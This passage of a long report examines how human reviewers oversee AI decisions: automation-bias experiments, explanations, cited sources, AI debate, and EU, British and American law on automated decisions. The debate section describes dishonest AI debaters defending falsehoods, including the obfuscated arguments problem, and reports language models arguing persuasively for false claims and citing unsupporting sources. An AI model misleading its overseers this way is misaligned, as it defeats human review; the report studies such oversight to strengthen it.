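Researchers need to know how people perform without AI advice to separate lack of skill from the effect of the advice. The British readers had found 71% of the missed cancers on their own, so most of them could see what they later overlooked. The 2023 experiment had no such baseline, but its results by experience suggest that skill helps. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* also suggests this, because more advanced trainees were much less prone to automation bias. But that study had only 20 trainees, who read written case descriptions rather than images. Experienced doctors may also differ from beginners in confidence as well as in skill.

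Too much trust can affect a reviewer in two ways. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes people who follow a system without consulting evidence that contradicts it from people who know about that evidence and follow the system anyway. A reminder to check the evidence might help the first group but would do little for the second.

Eye tracking hints at which happened in the British experiment. When readers examined cancers that the AI had missed, their eyes settled on points in the image 0.44 times per second, compared with 0.47 without AI. That rate fell by only about 6%, while the share of cancers found fell by almost half, so many readers may have looked nearly as much as before but judged what they saw differently. Pesapane instead attributes the missed cancers to a contracted visual search. An average for the whole image cannot settle the question, because it does not show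 whether readers looked at the tumour.

Asking reviewers for their reasons is less precise but can also help. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, some trainee radiologists who changed a rating after seeing the AI's output said that it had pointed out something they had overlooked, while others said that they trusted it more than themselves. Those whose confidence changed but whose rating did not mostly said that they trusted the AI. People do not always know why they changed their minds, but these answers at least show that a change towards the AI's view does not always come from blind trust.

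Participants in the aircraft experiment received the same kind of advice from an AI and from a human analyst, so the results can separate trust in machines from trust in advice generally. Members of the public changed their answers in 12.1% of trials after advice from the AI and 11.1% after advice from the analyst. Cadets changed theirs in 6.5% and 6.1% of trials, respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant. If people defer about as much to a human colleague as to an AI, warning them specifically about machines will address only a small part of the problem.

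In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2,784 people checked labels that an AI had suggested. They corrected fewer wrong labels when a correction took extra effort. People with favourable attitudes to AI also corrected fewer. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, notes that earlier studies found conflicting effects of time pressure, possibly because the effect depends on the task.

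An institution can also reduce the workload by sending reviewers only the doubtful cases, but this depends on how well the system flags its own mistakes. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared AI agents that audited medical records. Two of them were almost equally accurate, at 72.8% and 72.5%, yet people had to review 39.2% of cases for one and 29.6% for the other to reach the same reliability target. Alternatively, the system can give no answer when its confidence is low. *Selective Prediction*, a 2025 experiment with clinicians, found that this reduced the overall harm from automation bias but increased false negatives, where a clinician misses a real problem.

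Experiments reveal least about penalties for disagreeing, because participants can usually override the AI without risking their jobs. The closest test, a study in Romeo and Conti's review, found that people choosing job candidates checked more carefully after a warning that the AI might be wrong, but not significantly more after a reminder that they were responsible for the decision. That study tested pressure to be careful, whereas an official may face pressure to agree. In the Commission's interviews, professionals said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness and did not want to challenge its guidelines. Only 13 people took part, but their answers suggest that reviewers may approve a recommendation they believe is wrong, as some Polish job centre advisers had to do. In a laboratory experiment, such a reviewer would count as having caught the error.

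## Do sources, explanations or opposing arguments help reviewers of AI?

An AI system can supplement its recommendation with reasons, the documents it drew on, or an argument against the recommendation. It can also hide the recommendation until the reviewer has made a judgement. Researchers test these designs by giving different people different material for the same decisions and comparing the results.

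### Written reasons

MIT Solve, a programme that funds social enterprises, rejects about half of its applications in a first screening. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 228 people (72 staff members and experienced reviewers, and 156 students) screened 48 real applications to a health competition in spring 2024. They could read each application in full, with a timer set to two and a half minutes. They screened some applications alone and others with a recommendation from GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, shown either by itself or with a written rationale.

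The table shows how often the screeners' decisions matched GPT-4's.

| GPT-4's recommendation | Screener worked alone | Saw the recommendation | Also saw the rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Reject on a factual criterion | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| Reject on a matter of opinion | 24% | 44% | 56% |
| All applications | 54% | 73% | 75% |

Some criteria were factual, such as whether the applicant had built a prototype, and others were matters of opinion, such as whether the application was good enough to be worth an outside reviewer's time. The rationale made a clear difference only to rejections based on opinion, which are the hardest to check. Experts and students reacted about equally.

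The extra agreement would be good if GPT-4 was right, but there is no definitive list of which social enterprises deserve support, so the researchers used ratings by external judges. In the original paper, screeners who saw only the recommendation chose better applications than the other two groups. A later version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), found that both groups with AI did better than people working alone. Wright (2026) reports in a trade press article, *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, that the researchers have since concluded that only the recommendation without a rationale improved decisions, and that rationales discouraged people from overriding GPT-4 when it was wrong.

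The versions differ on whether rationales are better than no AI, but none finds them better than a recommendation alone. GPT-4's rejections also call for some caution, because the researchers set its pass mark so that it would reject more than half of the applications, and they call the exact threshold somewhat arbitrary.

Other experiments use questions with known answers. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to judge from a short profile whether a student had passed a course or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction by GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. Some also read a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation.

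People followed the prediction more often when it came with a neutral explanation, but they were no more accurate, even though they learned after every case whether they had been right. The neutral explanations seem to have increased agreement with wrong predictions at least as much as with correct ones. Extremely persuasive explanations slowed people down without clearly making them more likely to follow the prediction, perhaps because they noticed how hard the explanations were pushing it.

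*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that participants in an online study often spent little time on the AI's explanation.

### Reasons that a reviewer can check

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves decisions only if it lets a person verify the AI's answer. In one of their examples, an AI says that there is a way through a maze and draws the route. Finding the route might take a person several minutes, but tracing the line takes seconds. If the line crosses a wall, the person knows not to rely on it and can search the maze themselves.

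An AI that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend might explain that age and previous convictions mattered most. The reviewer can confirm both facts in the file and still not know whether this defendant will reoffend. Fok and Weld think that, for a single decision, it hardly matters whether an explanation faithfully describes what the system did. A correct route through a maze is useful even if the AI found it another way.

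One paper lists 29 experimental comparisons from earlier papers and classifies five as having explanations that allowed verification. In all five, the person and the AI together did better than either alone. That happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three, they also did better together when the person saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence.

The pattern depends on Fok and Weld's own judgment of which explanations allowed verification, and at least one of their classifications looks doubtful. They classified explanations for logical reasoning questions as unverifiable. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam. Those who saw only the AI's answer got 48.5% right, and those who also saw its explanation got 72.5%. The AI alone got 60%, so its explanations must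 have helped people correct some of its mistakes.

This result supports the theory more than the classification. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a careful reader can test each step of an explanation. Fok and Weld acknowledge that verification is a matter of degree and depends partly on the reader. Their argument implies that a rationale citing a classified report would give little help to a reviewer who could not read it.

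### Passages from the source

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) provides the most direct comparison between explanations and sources. Eighty online workers each judged whether 20 claims were true. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia articles to fool readers. One group saw only the claims. Each of the other groups also saw ten relevant Wikipedia paragraphs, an explanation by ChatGPT, both, or ChatGPT's arguments for and against the claim. ChatGPT's explanations gave the right answer for 78% of the claims.

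| What participants saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT's explanation was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |

Overall, people were about equally accurate with passages (73%) and with explanations (74%), but they took two and a half minutes per claim with passages and only one minute with explanations. A person who accepted every ChatGPT answer would have done slightly better than either group.

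Whether reviewers do better with the passages or the explanation depends on how often the AI is wrong. Compared with the explanation, the passages raised accuracy by 19 percentage points when ChatGPT was wrong and lowered it by 8 points when ChatGPT was right. If those effects held for systems of different accuracy, passages would lead to fewer mistakes only if the system was wrong more than about 30% of the time. An institution might still prefer passages for a more accurate system if accepting wrong advice is much worse than rejecting correct advice.

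People who read only ChatGPT's explanation could catch a mistake mainly when the explanation contradicted itself. In one, ChatGPT called a claim about the American judge Charles Evans Hughes false, then gave facts showing it was true. People who also had the passages usually relied on them to correct ChatGPT. Even so, adding passages to the explanation raised people's accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong only from 35% to 43%. With 16 people in each group, the difference could easily be due to chance.

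For 18.5% of the claims, the ten selected paragraphs left out at least some of the evidence needed to settle the question, and readers did worse on those claims.

### Citations that nobody opens

AI systems now often link to sources for their claims instead of showing the supporting passages. In 2025, Sunnie Kim and colleagues found that people relied less on a language model's wrong answers when it gave sources, but explanations made them rely more on both right and wrong answers.

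The links can be misleading, however. The same year, Kevin Wu and colleagues checked the sources that language models cited for medical answers. Even when GPT-4o could search the web, its sources failed to support about 30% of its individual statements, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement. Newer models may do better, but a reviewer could have found these problems by opening the links.

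Ordinary users rarely open the sources linked in AI search summaries. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When a Google search produced an AI summary, they clicked a link in the summary on about 1% of visits. Most were probably looking something up for themselves, and a reviewer whose job is to check should open more links. But an institution cannot assume that its reviewers open them just because they are there.

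Unopened links may even do harm. Yifan Ding and colleagues (2025) gave people a chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations, some of them chosen at random. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random. Those who checked the citations trusted the answers less, though people who already doubted the answers may have been more likely to check. An institution can log whether reviewers open the sources, which at least distinguishes reviewers who used the evidence from those who only had access to it.

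### Judging before seeing the recommendation

Reviewers who record a judgement before seeing the AI's have to examine the case themselves, and they then have a view to defend. Early results were encouraging. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that having people decide first reduced their acceptance of wrong AI advice more than explanations did. In 2022, Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues found that veterinary radiologists agreed with an AI less often when they had made their own reading first.

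Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, found the opposite. They asked 298 people to predict whether each of 15 university students would graduate or drop out. Half recorded a prediction before seeing the AI's, and half saw the AI's immediately. The AI was wrong about four students. People who judged first had about 60% higher odds of accepting its wrong predictions.

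Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already put time into a case were more open to the AI's view. People whose first answer matched the AI's mistake may also have taken the match as confirmation. Everyone saw the same four wrong predictions and no others, so the result may depend on the particular students in those cases. In the Milan mammography experiment, where radiologists did the work they were trained for, the order made almost no difference.

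These results do not support treating an initial judgement as a reliable safeguard, but it does show what the reviewer would have decided without the AI. In Spillner's experiment, people who judged first were right 67% of the time before seeing the AI's prediction, and they changed their minds in about 35% of disagreements. Final accuracy across the whole experiment was 73%, which was better than people's unaided judgement but no better than the AI's own accuracy.

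Some software now enforces this order. *DOCUEVAL* (Zhang, Lu and Zhu, 2025) presents a tool for evaluating documents such as grant applications and research papers. The tool hides the AI's assessment until the reviewer has finished an independent one. It then shows the two side by side, with the AI's reasons, extracts from the document and the relevant guidelines. The reviewer can mark mistakes in the AI's reasoning.

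Zhang and colleagues demonstrated the tool on a simulated review of one research paper but did not test whether it helped human reviewers catch errors. Reviewers do a whole evaluation themselves before they check the AI's claims. Zhang and colleagues write that the extracts let reviewers verify those claims without redoing the evaluation, but the design still saves them little time, and saving time is often the reason for using AI.

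### Arguments for and against

Showing people the case against the AI's answer can also make them less credulous. In the fact-checking experiment, when ChatGPT's ordinary explanation was wrong, people who read its arguments on both sides were right 56% of the time, compared with 35% for those who read the ordinary explanation. But when that explanation was right, the people who read both sides were less accurate by 14 percentage points. On these figures, two-sided arguments reduce mistakes only if the AI is wrong more than about 40% of the time.

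*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested people who could not easily work out the answers themselves. The 125 participants, all high school graduates, were given difficult problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, along with answers from the AI model DeepSeek R1. Each participant judged eight answers, four of which were wrong.

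| Shown with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% | 40% |
| The AI's full written reasoning | 46% | 25% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 49% | 34% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 42% | 26% |
| Arguments for and against | 53% | 32% |

Palod and colleagues' figures do not support their conclusion that only the two-sided arguments helped people distinguish right answers from wrong ones. People who saw the full reasoning were just as accurate overall, at 60.4%, as those who saw the two-sided arguments. They rejected fewer wrong answers but also fewer correct ones. With only 25 people in each group, most of the differences could be due to chance.

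None of these groups would help much in reviewing a fairly accurate system. A person who rejects 53% of wrong answers and 32% of correct ones reduces errors only if more than about 38% of the answers are wrong. If the AI were wrong 10% of the time, then in every 100 answers that person would correct about 5 wrong ones and overturn about 29 correct ones.

Part of the problem is that a language model can argue well for a falsehood. One false claim in the fact-checking experiment was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins. ChatGPT asserted this when arguing for the claim, and correctly put him fifth when arguing against it. Both arguments cited Wikipedia and neither was rebutted, so readers without the passages had to guess which to believe.

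### How a debate works

AI debate lets each side answer the other. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed it in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

Suppose a judge has to decide whether a benefit claimant earned wages in March. The judge cannot read the 200-page file, but two AI systems can. The organisers assign System A to argue that she did and System B that she did not. System A quotes a bank statement showing a payment from her employer on March 28. Software finds those exact words in the file and marks the quotation as verified. System B replies with a verified quotation from the employer's letter, which describes the payment as overdue wages for January. The systems exchange arguments for a fixed number of rounds, and then the judge decides.

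System A had no reason to mention the letter, and a judge who heard only System A would not have known about it. The idea behind debate is that each side wins by exposing the other's omissions and mistakes, and that a false answer is usually harder to defend than to attack.

In an early experiment in 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues gave people written arguments for two competing answers to hard questions about a long text, but the arguments did not help them choose the right answer. Later experiments with longer exchanges were more successful.

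Julian Michael and colleagues at New York University (2023) had people, rather than AI systems, do most of the arguing. The debaters had read a long story, but the judges saw only the arguments and quotations. Judges chose the correct answer 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after questioning a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer in half of the cases. Human debaters argued more skilfully than the AI systems of the time. With more skilled advocates, judges became more accurate in debates but less accurate with a single adviser.

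Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) used language models as debaters on the same kind of reading questions, each with two possible answers. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they saw neither the story nor any arguments. Weaker language models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate, because it helped the debater arguing for the correct answer more than its opponent.

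Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) used language models in every role and added questions about mathematics, computer code, logic and images. Judges did better with debate than with a single adviser on all the tasks when the adviser's side was chosen at random. They also did better with debate than alone when the debaters had a text that the judge could not see, but on the other tasks this comparison gave mixed results. Judges who could read the text themselves did better than those who had only the debate, so debate only partly made up for not seeing the evidence.

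These comparisons favour debate in one respect, because the single adviser is wrong half the time and so is much less reliable than most systems an institution would use. Kenton and colleagues therefore also let the AI systems choose which answer to defend. Judges still accepted wrong answers less often after a debate than after hearing a single adviser.

Reading questions also have answers that the text settles, and judges seldom have strong feelings about them. Salman Rahman and colleagues (2025) tested debate on disputed factual claims about COVID-19 and climate change. Human judges were 4 to 10 percentage points more accurate with two AI advisers on opposite sides than with one. The gain was larger for people who held mainstream views, but people with sceptical views also became more accurate. The improvement was smaller than in some of the reading experiments, but the questions were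 closer to real disputes.

### A flaw that neither side can find

For debate to work, the honest side must be able to show what is wrong with a false argument. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a case in which the honest side cannot do this, now known as the obfuscated arguments problem. They had seen it when people debated physics questions.

An argument with 100 plausible steps can reach a false conclusion because one step is wrong. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false but be unable to find the mistake, and the dishonest debater can make the argument without knowing where the flaw is. If the judge has time to check only one step and the honest debater picks it at random, there is a 99% chance that the step will be sound.

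If the honest debater said that there must be a mistake somewhere, the judge would have no way to tell whether this was true, because a dishonest debater could say the same about a long argument that was entirely correct.

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a partial solution in 2025, called prover-estimator debate. One AI system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. Another, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability of being true. The prover then picks one probability to challenge as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim alone. The estimator only has to give probabilities that the prover cannot show to be wrong, so it doesn't have to find any flaw in the prover's argument. A prover that doesn't know where the flaw is will struggle to show that the probabilities are wrong.

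They proved that an honest debater can win under this procedure without needing much more computing power than its opponent, but only if the argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities do not change the conclusion. The 100-step argument is not stable. If every step is necessary and the steps are independent, lowering the probability of each from 100% to 99% lowers the probability of the conclusion from 100% to 37%. An honest prover would need a more stable argument, perhaps one with several separate lines of support, and some true claims may have no such argument.

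The result is a mathematical proof about idealised debaters, so it does not show how often the problem arises with real systems or whether human judges could follow the procedure. Marie Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2025) set out what a developer would have to establish before relying on debate to keep a powerful AI honest. One requirement is that a system that does well in debates is mostly honest, which would not be met if obfuscated arguments often won.

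### Debaters and special advocates

A debater, like a special advocate in a closed hearing, knows material that someone else cannot see and has the job of attacking a case that might otherwise go unanswered. The experimental finding that a debate works better than a single adviser supports the Canadian Supreme Court's view that a judge needs to hear from an informed opponent.

In the debate experiments, however, the person without access is the judge, who therefore depends more on the two sides than a British or Canadian judge would.

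The debaters also have two advantages over special advocates. Both debaters can read the whole text, whereas a special advocate depends on the opposing side, the government, for disclosure. Software can immediately check a debater's quotations against the original, which nobody could do for the summaries in Mohamed Harkat's case.

Verifying a quotation shows only that the words are in the file. If the file is a summary, the software will also verify quotations that repeat the summary's mistakes. Two AI systems debating Parhat's detention could have quoted the intelligence documents accurately, but neither could have told the judge who had made the underlying reports.

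A debater also cannot supply facts that only the affected person knows. If the employer's letter about the January wages had not been in the file, System B would have had nothing to quote, but the claimant could easily have explained the payment.

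## What does the law require of a person who reviews a machine's decision?

Rules on automated decisions can require a human to take part, give that person authority to change the decision, or ensure that they have the information they need to disagree with it. Most do the first, and few do all three. A benefit claimant, for example, can explain a late wage payment only if she learns that it counted against her, and her explanation helps only if the official who hears it can change the result.

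### Decisions without a human

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has restricted automated decisions since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The automatic refusal of an online loan application is one such decision.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) treats Article 22 of the GDPR as a prohibition on solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, which applies even if the person affected never invokes it. Such a decision is allowed only if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person must be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

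Article 22's prohibition covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an organization might try to avoid it by having an employee approve every result. The article does not specify what that employee must do. In guidelines revised in 2018, which do not bind the courts, European privacy regulators said that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

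In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in a case brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated over suspected fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that Uber had not shown that their role was much more than symbolic. The burden of proof on Uber matters because an outsider can hardly ever show what a reviewer did with a file. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, consider it almost impossible to prove from outside that a human really made a decision.

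### When a score is the decision

A German woman, whom the court papers call OQ, was refused a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what information it held about her. It told her the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its business partners made the actual decisions.

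The CJEU rejected that defence in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA ruling. The German court had found that a bank refuses a loan in almost all cases if the applicant's score is too low. The CJEU held that when a score plays such a "determining role", producing it is already an automated decision. Article 22 then prohibits the scoring unless an exception applies.

The judges were worried about a gap in the law: if the bank alone made the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its score, and the bank could not explain it because lenders generally don't have the information. The bank employee was in much the same position as the Dutch benefits officials. The CJEU closed the gap for the applicant by placing the duty to explain on the agency, but it did not require anyone to give the bank employee more information.

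A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the result depended on a factual finding about how lenders used the score. The CJEU set no threshold for how much reliance on the score was enough. A high refusal rate does not show whether a bank's staff checked each case, and a bank could make its scores look less decisive by approving some low-scoring applicants at random.

The ruling also concerned a score that one company sold to another. It is less clear how the ruling applies when one organisation both produces the score and makes the decision, although that organisation at least has the information to explain it. EDPS recommends a "presumption of automation by default" wherever reviewers rely heavily on a system's recommendations. That presumption would cover both situations, but EDPS presents it as practical advice, not an interpretation of the law.

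In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to Article 22 that, according to the digital rights network EDRi (2026), would turn the prohibition into a permission with conditions. A company could call an automated decision necessary for a contract even if a human could make the same decision. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early compromise text from the member states appeared to drop these changes. The member states agreed on their negotiating position in October 2026, but White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that talks cannot begin until the European Parliament has agreed on its own. The current Article 22 still applies.

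### What counts as an explanation

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a woman known as CK a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit check had found that she could not afford it. The firm that ran the check, now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria, told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The score it sent her indicated very good credit, which contradicted the assessment behind the refusal.

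An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the firm had not explained itself adequately, but the firm gave CK nothing more, so she went to court again to enforce the ruling. The Vienna court appointed an expert, who said that CK needed her own data, the formula, the value the firm had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert said the firm should also provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after hers, so that she could check that this information was true.

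The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) gave her a right to a different kind of explanation. The firm must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, in a form she can understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough. The CJEU suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how far different data would have changed the result.

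A fluent rationale from a language model would presumably fail the "actually applied" standard if it did not reflect what produced the answer. The CJEU also held that complexity does not excuse a company from explaining, so a company that cannot find out why its model refused someone may be unable to comply.

The explanation is also hard for the recipient to check. CK could tell that something was wrong because the score she received contradicted the refusal. If the firm had sent a false explanation that was consistent with the refusal, she would have had no such clue. The expert had recommended giving her a list of other people's scores, but the CJEU did not give her one.

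When a company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it must give the disputed information to the privacy authority or the court, which decides how much the person who asked for the explanation may see. National law cannot exclude trade secrets from the right of access as a general rule, as Austrian law did. This procedure resembles a closed hearing without a special advocate, although a court can appoint an expert, as the Vienna court had done.

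### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts duties on the people who build and use "high-risk" AI, a category that includes many systems for hiring, education, credit and public benefits. The European Commission estimated that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market would qualify.

Article 14 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, and to interpret, disregard or reverse its output. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to choose overseers with the "necessary competence, training, and authority". The Act therefore requires a human overseer with authority more clearly than the GDPR does. But the information it requires overseers to have is mostly about the system, so an overseer may learn how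 often a hiring tool makes mistakes without seeing what a particular applicant's former employer said.

For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, Article 14 of the EU AI Act generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. The second confirmation helps less if both people see only the same blurred photograph.

Article 14 also requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier believe that no earlier EU law had explicitly mentioned a cognitive bias. They find the duty weak, since a provider might satisfy it with a warning in the manual. Many causes of automation bias, such as workload and training, are under the deployer's control, but the Act mentions the bias only in the provider's duties. The Commission's own experiment supports this criticism, because professionals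 warned about a biased system still followed it about as much as others followed a fair one.

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the word "effectively" in Article 14 should be read as requiring measures that make automation bias less likely. They acknowledge that this would be hard to enforce, because one bad decision does not prove bias when a careful reviewer can also be wrong, and repeating the review as an experiment would be expensive. They expect courts to rely on experts who examine the conditions of review, for example by checking timestamps for signs that staff approved cases too quickly.

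The system's provider and the person overseeing it may disagree about what counts as a mistake. Suppose a hiring system selects three of ten women and four of ten men for interviews. The women's selection rate is 75% of the men's, so the system fails if the provider's minimum is 80%. But selecting one more woman would make the rates equal, and EU discrimination law depends more on context than on such ratios. The person overseeing the system could reasonably conclude that it had done nothing wrong.

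Some systems may be exempt from these duties because the Act lets providers decide for themselves that certain systems in the listed areas are not high-risk. One exception covers systems that look for patterns in past decisions and are not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. But a system can influence people without being meant to. In the Milan experiment, radiologists sometimes changed completed readings to match wrong AI ratings.

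Laux and Ruschemeier want the details to come from technical standards, which European standards bodies write to help companies comply with the Act. They propose a clause requiring providers, and ideally deployers, to keep up with research on how people work with AI. A standard might include a checklist of known causes of automation bias, or it might require companies to test each oversight arrangement, though Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that regulators would impose such a costly test on every high-risk system.

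The case for leaving the details to standards is fairly strong. Research findings change, and some conflict, such as those on whether reviewers should judge a case before seeing the AI's answer. A law that required one method everywhere could therefore do harm. However, companies may have too much influence over the standards, and a checklist can become another formality. Legislators, more than engineers, should also decide how much error is acceptable.

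Legislators amended the Act in 2026, although Laux and Ruschemeier had thought the year before that an amendment was unlikely soon. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that EU governments gave final approval in June. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the high-risk duties will now apply from December 2, 2027 for the listed areas, such as hiring and benefits, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

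Organisations that meet these duties may still break the GDPR. A trained official with full authority could follow a score so closely that, under the SCHUFA ruling, the score counts as the decision.

Article 86 of the Act gives people a separate right to ask for an explanation when a deployer uses the output of a listed high-risk system to make a decision that seriously affects them. The explanation must cover the main elements of the decision and the role the system played. Unlike Article 22, this right covers decisions that a human made with an AI system's help. But the deployer has to provide the explanation, and a deployer that bought the system may know as little about a particular score as SCHUFA's customers did.

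### Britain's "meaningful human involvement"

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and rewrote the rule on automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, so a token signature should not be enough to stop it from counting as one. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, which is the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics.

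The Act also now lets organisations make most significant decisions without a human, provided that they tell the person affected about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. The British rule therefore defines human involvement more clearly than the EU's, but less often requires it before a decision is made.

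The Act does not specify what a reviewer must know. Before the Act, the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, said in guidance on AI that reviewers should have real influence, weigh the recommendation against all the available input data, and consider other relevant factors. By that standard, the British staff who check requests for benefit advances without seeing a risk score are probably meaningfully involved. Ministers can make regulations that define particular arrangements as meaningful or not, so the standard could become stricter or looser without a new Act.

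### Two American cases

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22. People have instead relied on the constitutional right to due process, which requires the government to use fair procedures before it takes away someone's liberty or property.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered the prison sentence of Eric Loomis, whom prosecutors had linked to a drive-by shooting. He had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS, a commercial tool, rated him a high risk for reoffending, and the sentencing judge mentioned the rating. The tool's maker kept secret how it weighted the factors behind its ratings.

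The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence. Loomis could check the answers and criminal records used to produce his COMPAS score, and the judge had other reasons for the sentence and was free to disagree with the score. The court held that judges could consider the score but could not let it determine whether someone went to prison or for how long. Future reports giving judges these scores had to warn, among other things, that the method was secret, that nobody had validated the tool for Wisconsin's population, and that some studies suggested it might rate minority offenders too harshly.

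The sentencing judge had authority, but neither he nor Loomis could see how the tool produced the score. The warnings have the same weakness as the AI Act's awareness duty, since they give a judge reason to trust every score less but don't show which scores are wrong. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem.

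Teachers in Houston did better in court the following year. Their school district used a private company's scores, based on students' test results, to help decide which teachers to dismiss. The company treated its software as a trade secret. The teachers' expert received limited access but could not reproduce the scores, and the district did not check them either. The district admitted that mistakes could occur, and correcting one teacher's score could change other teachers' scores.

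In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge ruled that the teachers' due process claim could go to trial because they had no meaningful way to make sure their scores were correct. He did not think the company necessarily had to reveal its secrets. The district could instead stop using secret scores to dismiss people. In a settlement that October, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores they could not verify.

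The rulings conflict less than they appear to, because the Wisconsin court treated the score as one consideration among several, while in Houston it could be the main reason a teacher lost a job. Neither decision binds courts across the country, and the Houston case settled before any court finally decided the teachers' claim. Still, the Houston judge took the secrecy more seriously. If nobody outside the company can check a score, checking the information that went into it will not reveal a faulty calculation.

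### A right to an explanation and access to evidence

The rules differ in what they give the reviewer and the affected person:

| Rule | Human takes part | Reviewer has authority | Reviewer's information | Affected person's information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes, with exceptions | Only in regulators' guidelines | All relevant data, according to the guidelines | An explanation, if the decision was automated |
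| AI Act | Yes, for high-risk systems | Yes | The system's abilities and limits | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| British Act of 2025 | Often only on request | Only in the regulator's guidance | All available data, according to the guidance | Information about the automated decision |
| *Loomis* | Yes, a judge | Yes | The score, with warnings | The score and the data behind it |

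The CJEU's right to an explanation is the closest of these to the gist rule for secret evidence, because both exist so that a person can answer the case against them. But a suspect who receives the gist learns specific allegations, while a loan applicant may learn only which data counted and how they affected the result. The government may also have to drop evidence if it will not disclose the gist, and the Houston settlement worked similarly. The CJEU instead lets an authority or court balance the applicant's rights against a company's trade secrets, though the applicant should still be told something.

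Explaining a decision to the person it affects does not give the reviewer access to the evidence. After the SCHUFA ruling, a loan applicant can demand an explanation from the credit agency, but the bank employee still sees only a score. In Israel's closed hearings, by contrast, the judge reads the secret file and the detainee does not.

One protection can sometimes make up for the lack of the other. If the agency tells the applicant that an unpaid bill lowered her score, she can show the bank employee a receipt. But this helps only people who ask for an explanation and can recognise the mistake. An applicant whose score fell because of her nationality might see nothing wrong with her data, and someone who received a loan because of an error has no reason to ask.

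## How can an institution test whether its reviewers catch errors?

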